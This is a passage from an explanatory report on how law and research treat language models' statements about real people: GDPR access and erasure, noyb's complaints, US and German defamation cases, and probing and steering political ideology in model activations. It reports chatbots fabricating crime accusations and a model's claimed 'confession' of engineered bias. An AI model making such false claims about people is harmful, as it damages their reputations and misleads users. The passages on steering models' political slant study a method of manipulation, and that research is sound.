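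|---|---|---|
| Access | The company has to find out what the model holds about her and tell her | The company discloses the prompts, retrieved text and replies about her that it has kept |
| Correction | It has to correct the information in the model | It corrects stored replies and stops the product from repeating the error |
| Erasure | It has to remove the information from the weights | It deletes stored text and can block new replies with a filter |

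Whether anyone can reliably remove one person from a model is a separate, technical question. The GDPR also limits the right to erasure where freedom of expression requires it, which matters more for the minister than for the nurse.

The difference is greatest when a developer publishes a model's weights. On the Hamburg view, data protection law does not cover merely storing a language model on a server. If the original product hides Marwick's home address behind a filter, anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filter. She would then have to pursue each new operator over its outputs, and would have no claim over the weights they all share. This is a strong practical reason to prefer the EDPB's approach, although it doesn't show that the Hamburg authority has misread the law.

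Correction rests on the GDPR's accuracy principle, which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and up to date, and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Magnussen and Böhme point out that the OECD's privacy guidelines already included this principle in 1980. The Hamburg authority holds that it doesn't apply to a language model itself. If the weights do contain personal data, however, it is hard to see why the principle wouldn't apply. In the case of the lucky guess, there would be no record in the weights to correct. The useful remedy would be to train the model to decline to answer, so that it stops guessing about other people too.

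Whether a model contains personal data also matters when a developer trained it unlawfully. In the Hamburg authority's view, another company can still use such a model, because only the developer is responsible for the breach. The EDPB expects a company that deploys a model containing personal data to check first that the developer built it lawfully. If the developer uses the model itself, a data protection authority has to judge how far the original breach affects that use. The breach should leave later use unaffected only if the developer has since made the model anonymous.

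### The complaints against OpenAI

No European authority has yet ruled on these questions in either of the two complaints that the Austrian privacy organisation noyb has brought against OpenAI. noyb filed the first in April 2024, over a wrong date of birth, on behalf of an unnamed public figure who Fortune (2024) reported was Max Schrems, noyb's founder. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it could not stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong date and did not disclose where the date came from, so the complaint concerns access as well as accuracy. According to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the complaint moved from the Austrian authority to the Irish one, which passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. It was still pending late that year.

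The second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never been a public figure. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. Holmen has never been accused of any crime. But noyb (2025) points out that the reply correctly gave his home town, Trondheim, and the number and sex of his children, and that the age gap it gave between the boys was close to the real one.

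These details don't show that the weights contained data about Holmen. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, so it is a natural guess for someone with a Norwegian name. It is harder to guess that he has three sons, but a single reply can be right by luck. Asking the same model about similar Norwegian names would have been a better test. Since then, OpenAI has added web search to ChatGPT, and noyb accepts that this may make the false story less likely to reappear.

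noyb's legal argument doesn't depend on the weights. It argues that the output was false, that OpenAI failed to take every reasonable step to prevent this, and that OpenAI therefore breached the accuracy principle. An authority could agree without deciding whether models store personal data. The remedies go further, because noyb wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and also to fine-tune the model so that it gives accurate results about Holmen. It also asks for a temporary restriction on the use of his data, and suggests a fine.

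OpenAI's warning that its outputs may be inaccurate probably won't settle the matter. noyb reads it as an admission that the model can't comply with the accuracy principle. But the law requires only reasonable steps, so a regulator would have to decide what counts as reasonable for a system that can produce a new falsehood about anyone. noyb filed the complaint in Norway in March 2025, and the Irish authority had taken the lead by the end of June. About 20 months after the filing, noyb still listed it as pending.

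### The digital omnibus

The EU is revising the GDPR. The European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the digital omnibus in November 2025, and the member states' governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that a new Article 88bis in their text would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI models on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. Many developers already rely on this basis, but its use for training has been legally contested.

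noyb's *EU Member States plan “digital expropriation” of Europeans* attacked a leaked draft of the clause in September 2026. It objects that the law would automatically put AI companies' commercial interests above people's rights, even for people who have never used their products. The article is not yet law. The governments still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, which KIberblick expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

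Article 88bis would make it easier to justify using personal data, but it would not decide whether weights contain any. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. That would leave the dispute between the Hamburg and EDPB positions open. A legal basis for processing also does not remove the duty to keep data accurate, so even if the article became law as it stands, it would not by itself resolve Holmen's complaint, which concerns a false statement, not a lack of consent.

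## False statements about real people and who is at fault

Holmen complained under data protection law. People whom a chatbot falsely accuses can also sue under defamation law, which protects reputation. A court can decide such a case without determining whether the model's weights contain anything about the person, but it usually has to decide whether the company was at fault. This is difficult when no human wrote the accusation.

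### The elements of defamation

The rules differ between countries and between US states, but a defamation claim generally requires that the defendant made a false and damaging statement of fact about the person suing, communicated it to someone else, and was at fault to the degree the law requires. Many places also require proof of harm. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a court convicted Edda Marwick, the minister, of fraud in 2014.

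The statement is false and would damage any minister's reputation. Whether it counts as a statement of fact depends on how a reasonable reader would take it. As with personal data, a crime story the user asked for would probably not count. AI companies argue that even a plain answer may not count, because they warn users that chatbots make mistakes.

The statement must also be about the person who sues. A reply that mentions Marwick's office is clearly about the minister, but one that gives only the name could be about the nurse in Hull. If the model has merged the two women, readers would use the details around the name to judge which of them the claim is about.

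Publication means communicating the statement to at least one person other than its subject. If Marwick asks about herself and nobody else sees the reply, there is no publication. Holmen, too, found the story about the murders by asking about himself. A newspaper prints the same article for every reader, but a chatbot writes a new reply each time. Marwick would therefore have to show that somebody else received a similar reply, and the company holds most of the records that could prove it.

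The required fault depends on who is suing. In the United States, a private person such as the nurse can often win by showing negligence, meaning that the publisher did not take reasonable care. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", which the US Supreme Court defined in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) as knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. Despite its name, actual malice doesn't mean ill will.

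The rule exists because people who write about public affairs will sometimes get facts wrong, and many would keep quiet if any honest mistake could ruin them. The plaintiff must prove actual malice by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than civil cases usually require. Defendants rarely admit that they knew a story was false, so courts accept indirect evidence. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge Meghan Adams (2026) lists several kinds, including an invented story, a motive to defame and a refusal to acknowledge a known error.

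### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely said that the lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. According to the Taiwanese outlet 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), ChatGPT also called Walters the foundation's chief financial officer, a post he never held. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

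OpenAI first asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that ChatGPT's output does not count as publication. The court refused without giving reasons, as the law firm Haynes Boone notes. After both sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the main passages of her order, which gives three independent grounds for the ruling.

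One ground was that the reply had no defamatory meaning. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025) explains that under Georgia law, a statement can defame someone only if a reader could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts. Cason considered how a reader in Riehl's position would have understood the reply. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before, had read OpenAI's warnings, and was using a version whose training data ended before the lawsuit began. He also sat on the foundation's board and established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

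Cason also found no fault. She treated Walters, whose programme has an audience of more than a million, as a public figure who had to prove actual malice. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in trying to reduce errors, and Walters offered no rebuttal. He would have lost under the negligence standard too, because he had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it makes things up. Cason replied that this reasoning would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been.

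The remaining ground concerned damages. Walters admitted under questioning that he had suffered no actual damages, and he could not seek punitive damages because he had not first requested a retraction.

The result therefore gives little indication of how a case would end if the reader were more trusting and the plaintiff had lost something. Goldman's blog adds that if general warnings are enough to defeat a claim, no such lawsuit can succeed, and that judging OpenAI by industry practice favours OpenAI, which largely sets that practice. 報新聞 had found no report of an appeal by mid-November 2026.

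In a later suit against Google, a Utah man named Murray alleges the kind of harm that was missing from *Walters*. The complaint, excerpted in Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?*, says he lost clients and contracts after Google's AI made false sex-crime allegations about him. It also says that when he tried to explain, many people refused to listen or believed Google instead. If he can prove this, it would be hard to argue that nobody takes such output as fact.

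### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, complained publicly in December 2023 that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, had falsely linked him to a white supremacist. His October 2025 lawsuit is about 22 later statements, made between 14 August and 17 October 2025. According to these, women had accused Starbuck of sexual assault, he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and he had shot a man in the leg. Google does not claim that any of the statements are true.

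Google asked the Delaware court to dismiss the case, and Adams refused on 24 July 2026. At this stage, a judge assumes that the facts the plaintiff alleges are true. A Delaware judge dismisses the case only if the plaintiff could not possibly win, a test that is easier for plaintiffs to pass than the one federal courts use. Google assumed for this motion that AI output "can be defamatory", and Adams took no position on that point, so the ruling leaves open whether a company can defame someone through a chatbot.

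To show publication, Starbuck alleged that his children, his colleagues and two other people had received false statements about him. One of those two had asked him whether the assault allegations were true, and the other believed that he had taken part in the riot. He also alleged that Google's AI had put the number of users who had received false information about him at 2,843,917. Adams reasoned that if this might be true, other people had received falsehoods about him, and it was reasonable to infer that some of them had received the statements in the lawsuit. She thought Google was asking for too much detail, since no plaintiff could describe how each of a million readers came across a claim. But because the AI's replies may have differed between users, Starbuck will eventually have to show who received which statements, which Adams acknowledged could be difficult.

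Google relied heavily on *Walters*. Adams answered that the Georgia court had ruled only after seeing the evidence, and that Delaware law doesn't require the recipient to have believed the statement. Google's warnings to users were not in evidence, so she couldn't tell what they contained or who had seen them.

Starbuck's best evidence of actual malice is two letters he sent to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first of the 22 statements. Adams had not seen the letters. She found it possible that they identified the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible for the AI's output, who could have acted but did not. She also gave some weight to Starbuck's earlier posts on X, the AI's supposed confession of bias, and the allegation that it had invented sources.

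The invented sources are weaker evidence of actual malice than they would be if a journalist had made them up. Courts treat fabrication as a sign of actual malice because a journalist who makes up a source knows that it doesn't exist, but a model can make up a citation without anyone at Google knowing.

Google publicly responded that most of the allegations concerned Bard errors it had dealt with in 2023, according to the ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*. That defence doesn't cover the 22 statements from 2025. Google also said that a creative user can prompt a chatbot into saying something misleading. This is a stronger defence, and the prompts behind the 22 statements should show whether it applies.

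Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over similar claims by its chatbot. They settled in August 2025 for an undisclosed sum, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias and hallucinations.

### Keene v. Google

James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*, is suing Google over AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. Keene alleges that in May 2025 the summaries described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. In the series, Keene goes into a prison to win the trust of a suspected serial killer, so the mistake looks like a role error similar to the one Copilot made about Bernklau.

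Mealey's *Google* (2026) reports that Google argued its warnings would stop ordinary users from taking the summaries as fact. In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin, of the federal court in northern Illinois, let part of the case proceed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Durkin found that the parties disputed whether a warning had appeared, and treated Keene as a limited public figure who must prove actual malice. Federal courts require a plausible claim, not just a possible one, so Keene has passed a somewhat stricter test than Starbuck did.

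The complaint that Keene refiled on 14 October 2026 focuses on what Google knew. He alleges that he complained at least three times from May 2025 onwards, that Google privately apologised for an "unknown error", and that an Overview repeated the claim about a life sentence on 15 June 2026. If he can prove these dates, he will have shown that Google published essentially the same falsehood more than a year after he reported it, which is much better evidence of fault than Walters had.

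Few such cases exist so far. The law professor Eugene Volokh, whose posts appear in Reason's *Large Libel Models*, had counted nine claims in US courts by July 2026. Brian Hood, the Australian whistleblower, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 but never did. No US ruling described here holds an AI company liable.

### The Munich ruling

On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court ordered Google to stop repeating false claims that its AI Overviews had made about two publishers, including that they ran subscription scams. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) explains that German law distinguishes between passing on other people's content and making a statement of one's own. A conventional search engine passes content on, so it is liable only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. The Munich court held that an AI Overview is Google's own statement, because it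 combines sources into claims that appear in none of them.

Google argued that the rules for search engines should apply to AI summaries. The court replied that those rules exist because nobody could use the internet without search, whereas people can manage without the summaries. It also rejected the argument that users should check the answer themselves. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the court also reasoned that the search-engine rules would leave people harmed by machine-generated falsehoods without a remedy.

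Google faces fines of up to €250,000 per violation, but the order is temporary, and Security Management reports that Google plans to appeal. Because the order forbids Google from repeating the claims and awards no damages, the court did not need to find that anyone at Google knew they were false. The plaintiffs were companies, but the court's reasoning could also help individuals. In September 2025, a Hamburg court had already applied personality rights, which protect reputation under German law, to a chatbot's fabrication. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may settle the approach in a related unfair-competition case from Hamm.

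### Should the company be liable?

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders welcomed the Munich ruling. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) quotes them as saying that letting businesses blame faulty AI "would be a massive handout to companies" and would reward misconduct. They expect liability to push companies to build more trustworthy systems. They also point to an earlier case in which Air Canada was held responsible for what its chatbot told a customer.

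Volokh argues that disclaimers alone don't rule out liability, since a statement can be defamatory even if readers know it may well be wrong. People act on rumours they only half believe. He also quotes a warning that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models improve, because users who have found a model reliable on familiar subjects trust it on unfamiliar ones too.

The opposing case starts with the care developers already take. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that represented OpenAI against Walters, says that OpenAI leads the industry in reducing hallucinations and goes to great effort to warn users about the rest. On this view, a company that does both isn't even negligent. Cason's concern about liability for every error also supports the developers' side. A language model can write something new about anyone, so no company can check each sentence in advance. If every false sentence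 could lead to damages, a company might have to withdraw its product or stop it from discussing real people to be safe.

American companies probably can't avoid the question by relying on Section 230, the US law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), Volokh and the law professor Jane Bambauer explain why the law does not cover content that an AI system generates. Google's three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's case did not include Section 230.

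Fault depends largely on what the company could have done about the particular falsehood. Before anyone complains, it may have no reason to suspect that its chatbot falsely accuses a nurse in Hull of crimes. Once she reports this, the company can at least filter out the claim or her name, as Copilot filtered out Bernklau's name. The objection about impossible burdens is therefore strong for a first, unforeseen error but much weaker if the same error appears a year after a complaint.

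### Whose knowledge counts

Actual malice depends on what someone knew, and when a chatbot makes a false statement, more than one party's knowledge could be considered. As Volokh wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), the knowledge that matters is that of Google the company, not of its AI. A model may carry some information about its own mistakes, as Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma. But even if a similar signal was present when Google's AI wrote about the shooting, that would not amount to actual malice by Google.

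Adams applies a narrower rule, under which Starbuck must eventually show that the individuals responsible for the publication acted with actual malice, not just that the information was somewhere in the organisation. For a newspaper article, those individuals are usually the reporter and the editor. But the engineers who trained a chatbot never saw its reply, and the lawyers who opened Starbuck's letters may have had no power to change the model.

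Google argued that letters to its legal department don't show what its engineers knew. Adams would not rule out that the legal department shares responsibility for policing the output, because managing an AI product is a team effort. If courts accepted Google's argument in full, a company could protect itself by sending every complaint to an office with no control over the model. But if courts simply added together what different employees knew, they could find actual malice even though no single employee had acted with actual malice.

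Notice is also less useful when the falsehoods keep changing. The claim about the Capitol riot appears four times among Starbuck's 22 statements, while the one about the shooting appears only once, on the last date. A letter denying any part in the riot would have alerted Google to that false claim, but not to the one about the shooting, which the AI had not yet generated.

For the shooting, Starbuck's better argument is that Google was reckless because it knew its AI kept inventing crimes for him and let it continue. *Walters* doesn't rule this out. Cason decided that knowing a chatbot sometimes makes mistakes is not enough, but repeated false accusations of crimes against one named man are a far more specific warning.

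### The chatbot's confession

Starbuck alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives disagree with. Google replied that manipulative prompts had produced the admission. It also objected that Starbuck calls the AI a habitual liar yet asks the court to believe its figure of 2.8 million users. Adams declined to reject either of the AI's statements before seeing evidence. She thought it possible that the AI could examine its own programming and had accurately reported that Google designed it to defame people like Starbuck.

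That may be a fair application of Delaware's lenient test, but the admission is very weak evidence. A language model has no built-in way to inspect its own weights, which contain no record of why anyone chose the training data. It can't count the users who received a claim unless the product gives it access to usage logs. A model can invent a seven-digit number like 2,843,917 as easily as it can invent a birthplace, even if the number looks like an entry in such a log.

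The model could have information about the executives' motives only if someone had described them in its training data or its input. The training data surely contains many public accusations that technology companies are biased against conservatives, and a leading question could easily prompt the model to restate one as an admission.

Models can also be wrong about much simpler facts about themselves. The Anthropic researchers who traced refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku also studied how it adds two numbers. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1, much as people do when they write about addition. It had actually used one group of features to estimate the total and another to work out the last digit.

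The value of a confession depends on how often a model would make the same confession if it were false. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Google engineered such a bias. Suppose also that a biased model would confess in 60% of conversations like Starbuck's, and an unbiased one in 50%. After hearing the confession, the probability of engineered bias is:

(0.60 × 0.01) ÷ (0.60 × 0.01 + 0.50 × 0.99) ≈ 1.2%

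These numbers are invented, but anyone with access to the model could estimate how readily it produces confessions by asking it the same questions about left-wing activists, obscure people and made-up names, and by asking whether Google had engineered it to favour Starbuck. If it agreed with most of these suggestions, its confession about Starbuck would be almost no evidence.

According to the ABA Journal, another of Gemini's replies to a user included the claim that it had a "specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information" about Starbuck. The reply may only have summarised a conversation in which the user had pointed out the model's errors. But the claim is about the model's behaviour, so an expert could test it by asking about Starbuck in hundreds of new conversations. If the tendency were real, it would point to a defect in the product rather than a plan to harm him.

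### What inspecting the model could add

Looking inside the model would be better than asking it. With the weights, an expert could run the model without web search to see whether it still produced the accusations. The expert could then look for a feature that responds to Starbuck, check whether his name also activates features for sexual assault or violence, and ablate those features to see whether the accusations stop. Running the same tests on other similarly famous activists would show whether Starbuck was a special case.

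The results could help either side. If his name activated features for crime far more than comparable names did, that would support his claim that the model treats him differently. If the model recognised his name but lacked facts about him and made some up, as models often do when inventing biographies, that would support Google's description of the output as an ordinary hallucination.

Neither result would show what anyone at Google intended. A link between Starbuck and crime could come from deliberate training, but also from articles in which he accuses other people of crimes. In a newer model, it could also come from news coverage of his lawsuit, so the expert would need the versions Google was running between August and October 2025. The expert would also have to avoid steering the model towards the answer, because steering can produce false statements, including invented quotations,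 that no ordinary user ever saw.

Evidence of intent is more likely to be in the choice of training data, the instructions given to people who rated the model's answers, and employees' messages to one another. Starbuck can now request these records because the case has reached discovery, when the parties exchange evidence. A feature inside the model would be directly relevant to actual malice if the records showed that the people responsible for the AI's output had found it before August 2025, understood that it led to false accusations, and left it in place.

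## How politicians are placed on a left–right scale inside models

The Trump neuron in CLIP represents one person, but a model can also hold information that compares people, such as which of two senators is more conservative. In 2023, Patrick Wu and colleagues ranked lawmakers by asking a language model to compare them in pairs and calculating each lawmaker's position from the answers. Researchers can also use a probe to look for such a ranking in the model's internal activity before it answers. To train a probe, they need an independent score for each politician, and for the US Congress they usually use DW-NOMINATE.

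### DW-NOMINATE scores

DW-NOMINATE places members of Congress on a scale using only their recorded votes, so no one has to read the bills. It grew out of a method that the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal published in 1985. *Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Nourji, 2026) explains that the method rests on the idea that lawmakers who usually vote together are probably closer in ideology than those who rarely do. DW-NOMINATE gives each lawmaker a position, called an ideal point, and chooses the positions that best reproduce the actual votes. If Edda Marwick were a US senator who voted with one colleague on 90 of 100 bills and with another on only 20, the method would place her near the first colleague and far from the second.

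The scores have two dimensions. The probing studies use only the main one, which runs from −1 for the most liberal lawmakers to +1 for the most conservative. The other captures divisions that mattered in some periods, such as those over region and race.

DW-NOMINATE scores are based on how politicians vote, not why. A left-wing Democrat may reject a bill because it does too little, while Republicans reject it because it does too much, and DW-NOMINATE treats these votes as agreement. Members of the same party also vote together most of the time, so the scores follow party closely. This makes any probe trained on the scores harder to interpret.

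### One probe for each attention head

Kim and colleagues wrote 552 prompts, one for each person linked to the 116th Congress (2019–2021). The prompts covered 449 people from the House and 102 from the Senate, including replacements and non-voting delegates, and President Donald Trump. Each prompt asked for a statement by the named politician and began the answer with "In 2019, [name] said that". The researchers recorded the model's activity right after those words, before it made up a statement.

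They tested three open models with about seven billion weights each: Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b. Llama-2 has 32 layers with 32 attention heads in each, so the researchers trained 1,024 separate probes for it. A head's activity x consists of 128 numbers, so each probe has 128 coefficients, θ, and its predicted score is θ · x. Ridge regression picks the coefficients that minimise

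sum over lawmakers of (actual score − θ · x)² + λ × (sum of squared coefficients)

The part with λ is a penalty on large coefficients. Kim and colleagues set λ to 1 after trying several values.

Suppose a head's activity consisted of only two numbers, which were 2 and 1 for Senator Marwick. With coefficients of 0.3 and −0.2, the probe predicts 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If her actual score is 0.5, the squared error is 0.01, and the penalty is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13. Coefficients of 3.3 and −6.2 would also predict 0.4, but their penalty would be 49.33. The penalty discourages large coefficients because a probe that has them has often fitted quirks of the lawmakers it was trained on. That is a risk here because the probe has 128 coefficients and only 276 lawmakers to learn from.

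The researchers trained each probe on half of the lawmakers and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. They measured success with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings match and about 0 if they are unrelated. A probe that ordered five lawmakers correctly except for swapping two neighbours would score 0.9.

The best single head scored 0.854 in Llama-2, 0.846 in Mistral and 0.861 in Vicuna. Averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads raised these scores to 0.870, 0.864 and 0.885. Many of the high-scoring heads were in the middle layers.

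To check their method, Kim and colleagues shuffled the scores among the lawmakers. The correlation fell to about 0.15, so the probes can't predict just any set of labels. They also tried more flexible, non-linear probes, which did slightly better on Vicuna, slightly worse on Mistral and about the same on Llama-2. The lack of a consistent improvement supports the idea that these models represent the scale as a direction.

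### From lawmakers to news outlets

DW-NOMINATE scores are public, so the models may have memorised them. To test this, the researchers applied the same probes, without retraining, to 400 American news outlets. The prompts had the same form, with an outlet's name followed by "reported that". The researchers compared the results with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, a company whose panels of one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning analyst rate individual articles.

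The probes' predictions correlated with these ratings at 0.798 for Llama-2, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720 for Vicuna. News outlets don't vote in Congress, so they have no DW-NOMINATE scores for the models to have recalled. The direction must track something that lawmakers and outlets share. This could be ideology or a looser association with Republicans or Democrats, which outlets such as Fox News also have.

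### Party label or voting record

A probe could do well on the lawmaker test using only each person's party. Suppose the two parties are the same size and every Republican has a higher score than every Democrat, which is close to the truth for 2019 to 2021. A probe that gave all Democrats one value and all Republicans a higher one would have a rank correlation of 0.87 with the actual scores, about as high as the best results in the study.

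Real probes give each lawmaker a slightly different value, which makes it possible to estimate how much they pick up besides party. If a probe separates the parties perfectly, then

overall correlation = 0.75 + 0.25 × correlation within each party

By this formula, a probe that ordered the members of each party at random would score 0.75. Llama-2's score of 0.854 implies a correlation of about 0.42 within parties, and Vicuna's 0.885 implies about 0.54. This rough estimate suggests that the activity contains something beyond the party label, but that party accounts for most of the overall score.

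Another check by Kim and colleagues fits this explanation. They replaced each score y with sin(10y), which scrambles the order of the scores, and the best probes still reached 0.53 to 0.56. The scrambling preserves much of the difference between the parties. A typical Democrat's score of −0.4 becomes 0.76 and a typical Republican's score of 0.5 becomes −0.96, so a probe that detected only party could still do fairly well.

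Differences that probes pick up within a party could come from lawmakers' home states, or from how often newspapers call them moderates, rather than from their voting records. Training and testing a probe on Democrats alone would remove party as a cue. Comparing lawmakers from the same state would also remove home state, though newspaper descriptions could still have an effect.

To test how much the predictions depend on the name itself, Nourji asked models to write a politician's name backwards instead of producing a political statement. The best heads still predicted DW-NOMINATE scores, with correlations of 0.682 to 0.771 across three models. A familiar name therefore seems to bring up information about the politician's party or ideology even in a spelling exercise. This resembles the account by Geva and colleagues, in which early layers add a person's attributes at the end of a name. Nourji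 concludes that the probes do not separate ideology from the politician's identity, and calls for further controls that hold party constant and that use the names of people who aren't politicians.

Names of non-politicians matter because a linear probe returns a score for any input, including the name of a nurse, Edda Marwick. Most women in the 116th Congress were Democrats, so a woman's first name might be enough to move the prediction to the left. Marwick's score would then be a guess based on her name, but it would look just like the score of a senator about whom the model has learned a lot.

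### The European Parliament

Nourji also tested whether the result holds outside the United States, using 695 members of the European Parliament who served between 1999 and 2004. Political scientists had already applied the NOMINATE method to these members' votes, giving each member a left–right score comparable to the American ones. The prompts were the same except for the year and the name of the institution. The table shows the rank correlation for the best head in each model.

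| Test | Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, 2019–2021 | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| US Congress, 1999–2001 | 0.828 | 0.874 | 0.813 |
| European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |
| US Congress, name written backwards | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |

The models do contain information about where these Europeans stand, but much less of it. The probes worked almost as well for the Congress of the same years, so the age of the data is not the reason. Nourji suggests that English-language training data mentions individual European members less often, that much of the text about them is in other languages, and that left and right in Europe don't match liberal and conservative in America exactly. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Party may also matter, because knowing which of two parties someone belongs to determines most of the ordering in Congress,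 while the European Parliament has more groups and members from 15 countries.

Nourji ranked all of a model's heads by how well they predicted scores for Congress and for the European Parliament, and the two rankings correlated at 0.85 to 0.92. Rankings from the backwards-name task correlated with the political ones at only 0.48 to 0.62. Nourji takes this as evidence of a partly shared structure for political ideology. However, the American and European prompts had nearly the same wording, while the backwards-name prompt was quite different, so some of the similarity may come from the wording. Using the political prompts to predict something unrelated to politics, such as year of birth, would help rule this out.

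Kim and colleagues applied their American probe for Llama-2 directly to 411 political parties in other countries. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.531 with the parties' left–right scores from a database of election manifestos. The correlation was 0.920 in New Zealand, 0.916 in Australia and 0.845 in Britain, but weak or negative in some other countries. Most countries have only a few parties in the comparison, so the national figures are noisy. Still, the strongest results come from English-speaking countries, as one would expect if the models learned the scale mainly from American and other English-language text.

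A single scale may be too crude. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of France's National Front, which is usually called far right but has supported left-leaning economic policies. The paper splits left and right into four dimensions (economic, diplomatic, civil and social) and looks for a separate direction for each in eight open models. In Llama-3-8B, activity for the right-wing idea of free markets partly overlapped with activity for the left-wing idea of civil liberty. A probe trained on one left–right score can't distinguish the two ideas, so two politicians with the same predicted score may have little in common.

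### Readable and used

A probe can detect a senator's ideology in a model's activity even when the model is writing the senator's name backwards, a task that doesn't require this information. Steering provides some evidence that models do use it when they write about politics. While a model was writing, Kim and colleagues added α × σ × θ to the activity of the most predictive heads, where θ is the head's probe coefficients, σ is the usual variation in its activity, and α ranged from −30 (left) to 30 (right). Beyond that range, most of the text became incoherent. The researchers generated 1,134 short texts on nine issues, such as abortion and gun control, and had GPT-4o rate how liberal or conservative they were. On a sample of 21 texts, its ratings agreed closely with the average of ten human raters from across the political spectrum.

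When the researchers steered at least 64 heads, the correlation between α and the rating was 0.607 for Llama-2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. The correlation was highest for immigration and abortion. Steering also shifted what Llama-2 wrote about a nuclear energy law and a car workers' strike, which both came after its training data ended, so the model wasn't just repeating old articles. The steered text was sometimes inconsistent. For example, when steered rightward, Llama-2 wrote that everyone should be able to marry whomever they choose, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman.

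The later layers of Llama-2 also contain information that a probe can read but the model apparently doesn't use. One head in layer 26 predicted lawmakers' scores with a correlation of 0.840, nearly as well as the best head in the model. But steering the heads from layer 22 onwards had no measurable effect on the slant of the text (a correlation of −0.022, compared with 0.540 for the earlier layers). A high probe score is therefore weak evidence that a head affects the output.

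Two further tests would strengthen the causal evidence. Kim and colleagues used shuffled scores as a control for reading ideology, but they do not report steering the model along a shuffled or random direction. They also did not remove the ideology direction to see whether the model could still write a plausible statement for a conservative senator.

### Steering the model on other tasks

If the direction represents ideology in general, steering along it should also affect tasks other than writing opinions. Zhang (2025) tested this with Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*.

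For one task, Zhang had GPT-4o mini write 240 policy statements in the names of 40 members of Congress, then asked the three models whether each statement leaned liberal or conservative. Llama-2 labelled most statements conservative when Zhang steered it to the left, and most of the same statements liberal when Zhang steered it to the right, as if it were judging them relative to its own position. Qwen-2.5 mostly followed the same pattern. Zhang tried five settings, each with a different number of steered heads, and Llama-3.1 showed the opposite pattern in four of them.

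Zhang reports correlations as strong as 0.99 between steering strength and the average label. Each correlation is based on only seven averages, one for each steering strength, so it shows that the labels moved steadily in one direction but gives little indication of how far. The Llama-3.1 result shows that a direction with the same name can work differently in another model.

Zhang also asked the models how a liberal or a conservative would vote if choosing between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The simulated liberal almost always chose Biden, however strong the steering. Steering to the right made Llama-3.1's simulated conservative choose Trump more often, as expected, but made Llama-2's choose Biden more often. It barely changed the choices of Qwen-2.5's simulated conservative. Zhang suggests that simulated votes depend partly on other information, such as the voter's social identity, and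 that developers may have trained the models to be cautious about elections.

In a third task, Llama-2 had to rewrite the 240 statements to make them politically neutral. GPT-5 rated the rewrites as more liberal after leftward steering and more conservative after rightward steering. One leftward rewrite of a sentence on transgender rights added a reference to "systemic oppression". So the direction affects judgements and wording more reliably than simulated behaviour, at least in these small models.

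Zhang (2026), in a thesis also titled *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, extended the method to pictures. In Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts images, Zhang applied a direction learned from text to official portraits of 550 members of Congress, and reports that the direction also tracks visual signs of ideology. The model could do this without recognising anyone, because a portrait shows a person's sex, approximate age and often race, all of which correlate with party in Congress.

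### Congressional tweets and invented quotations

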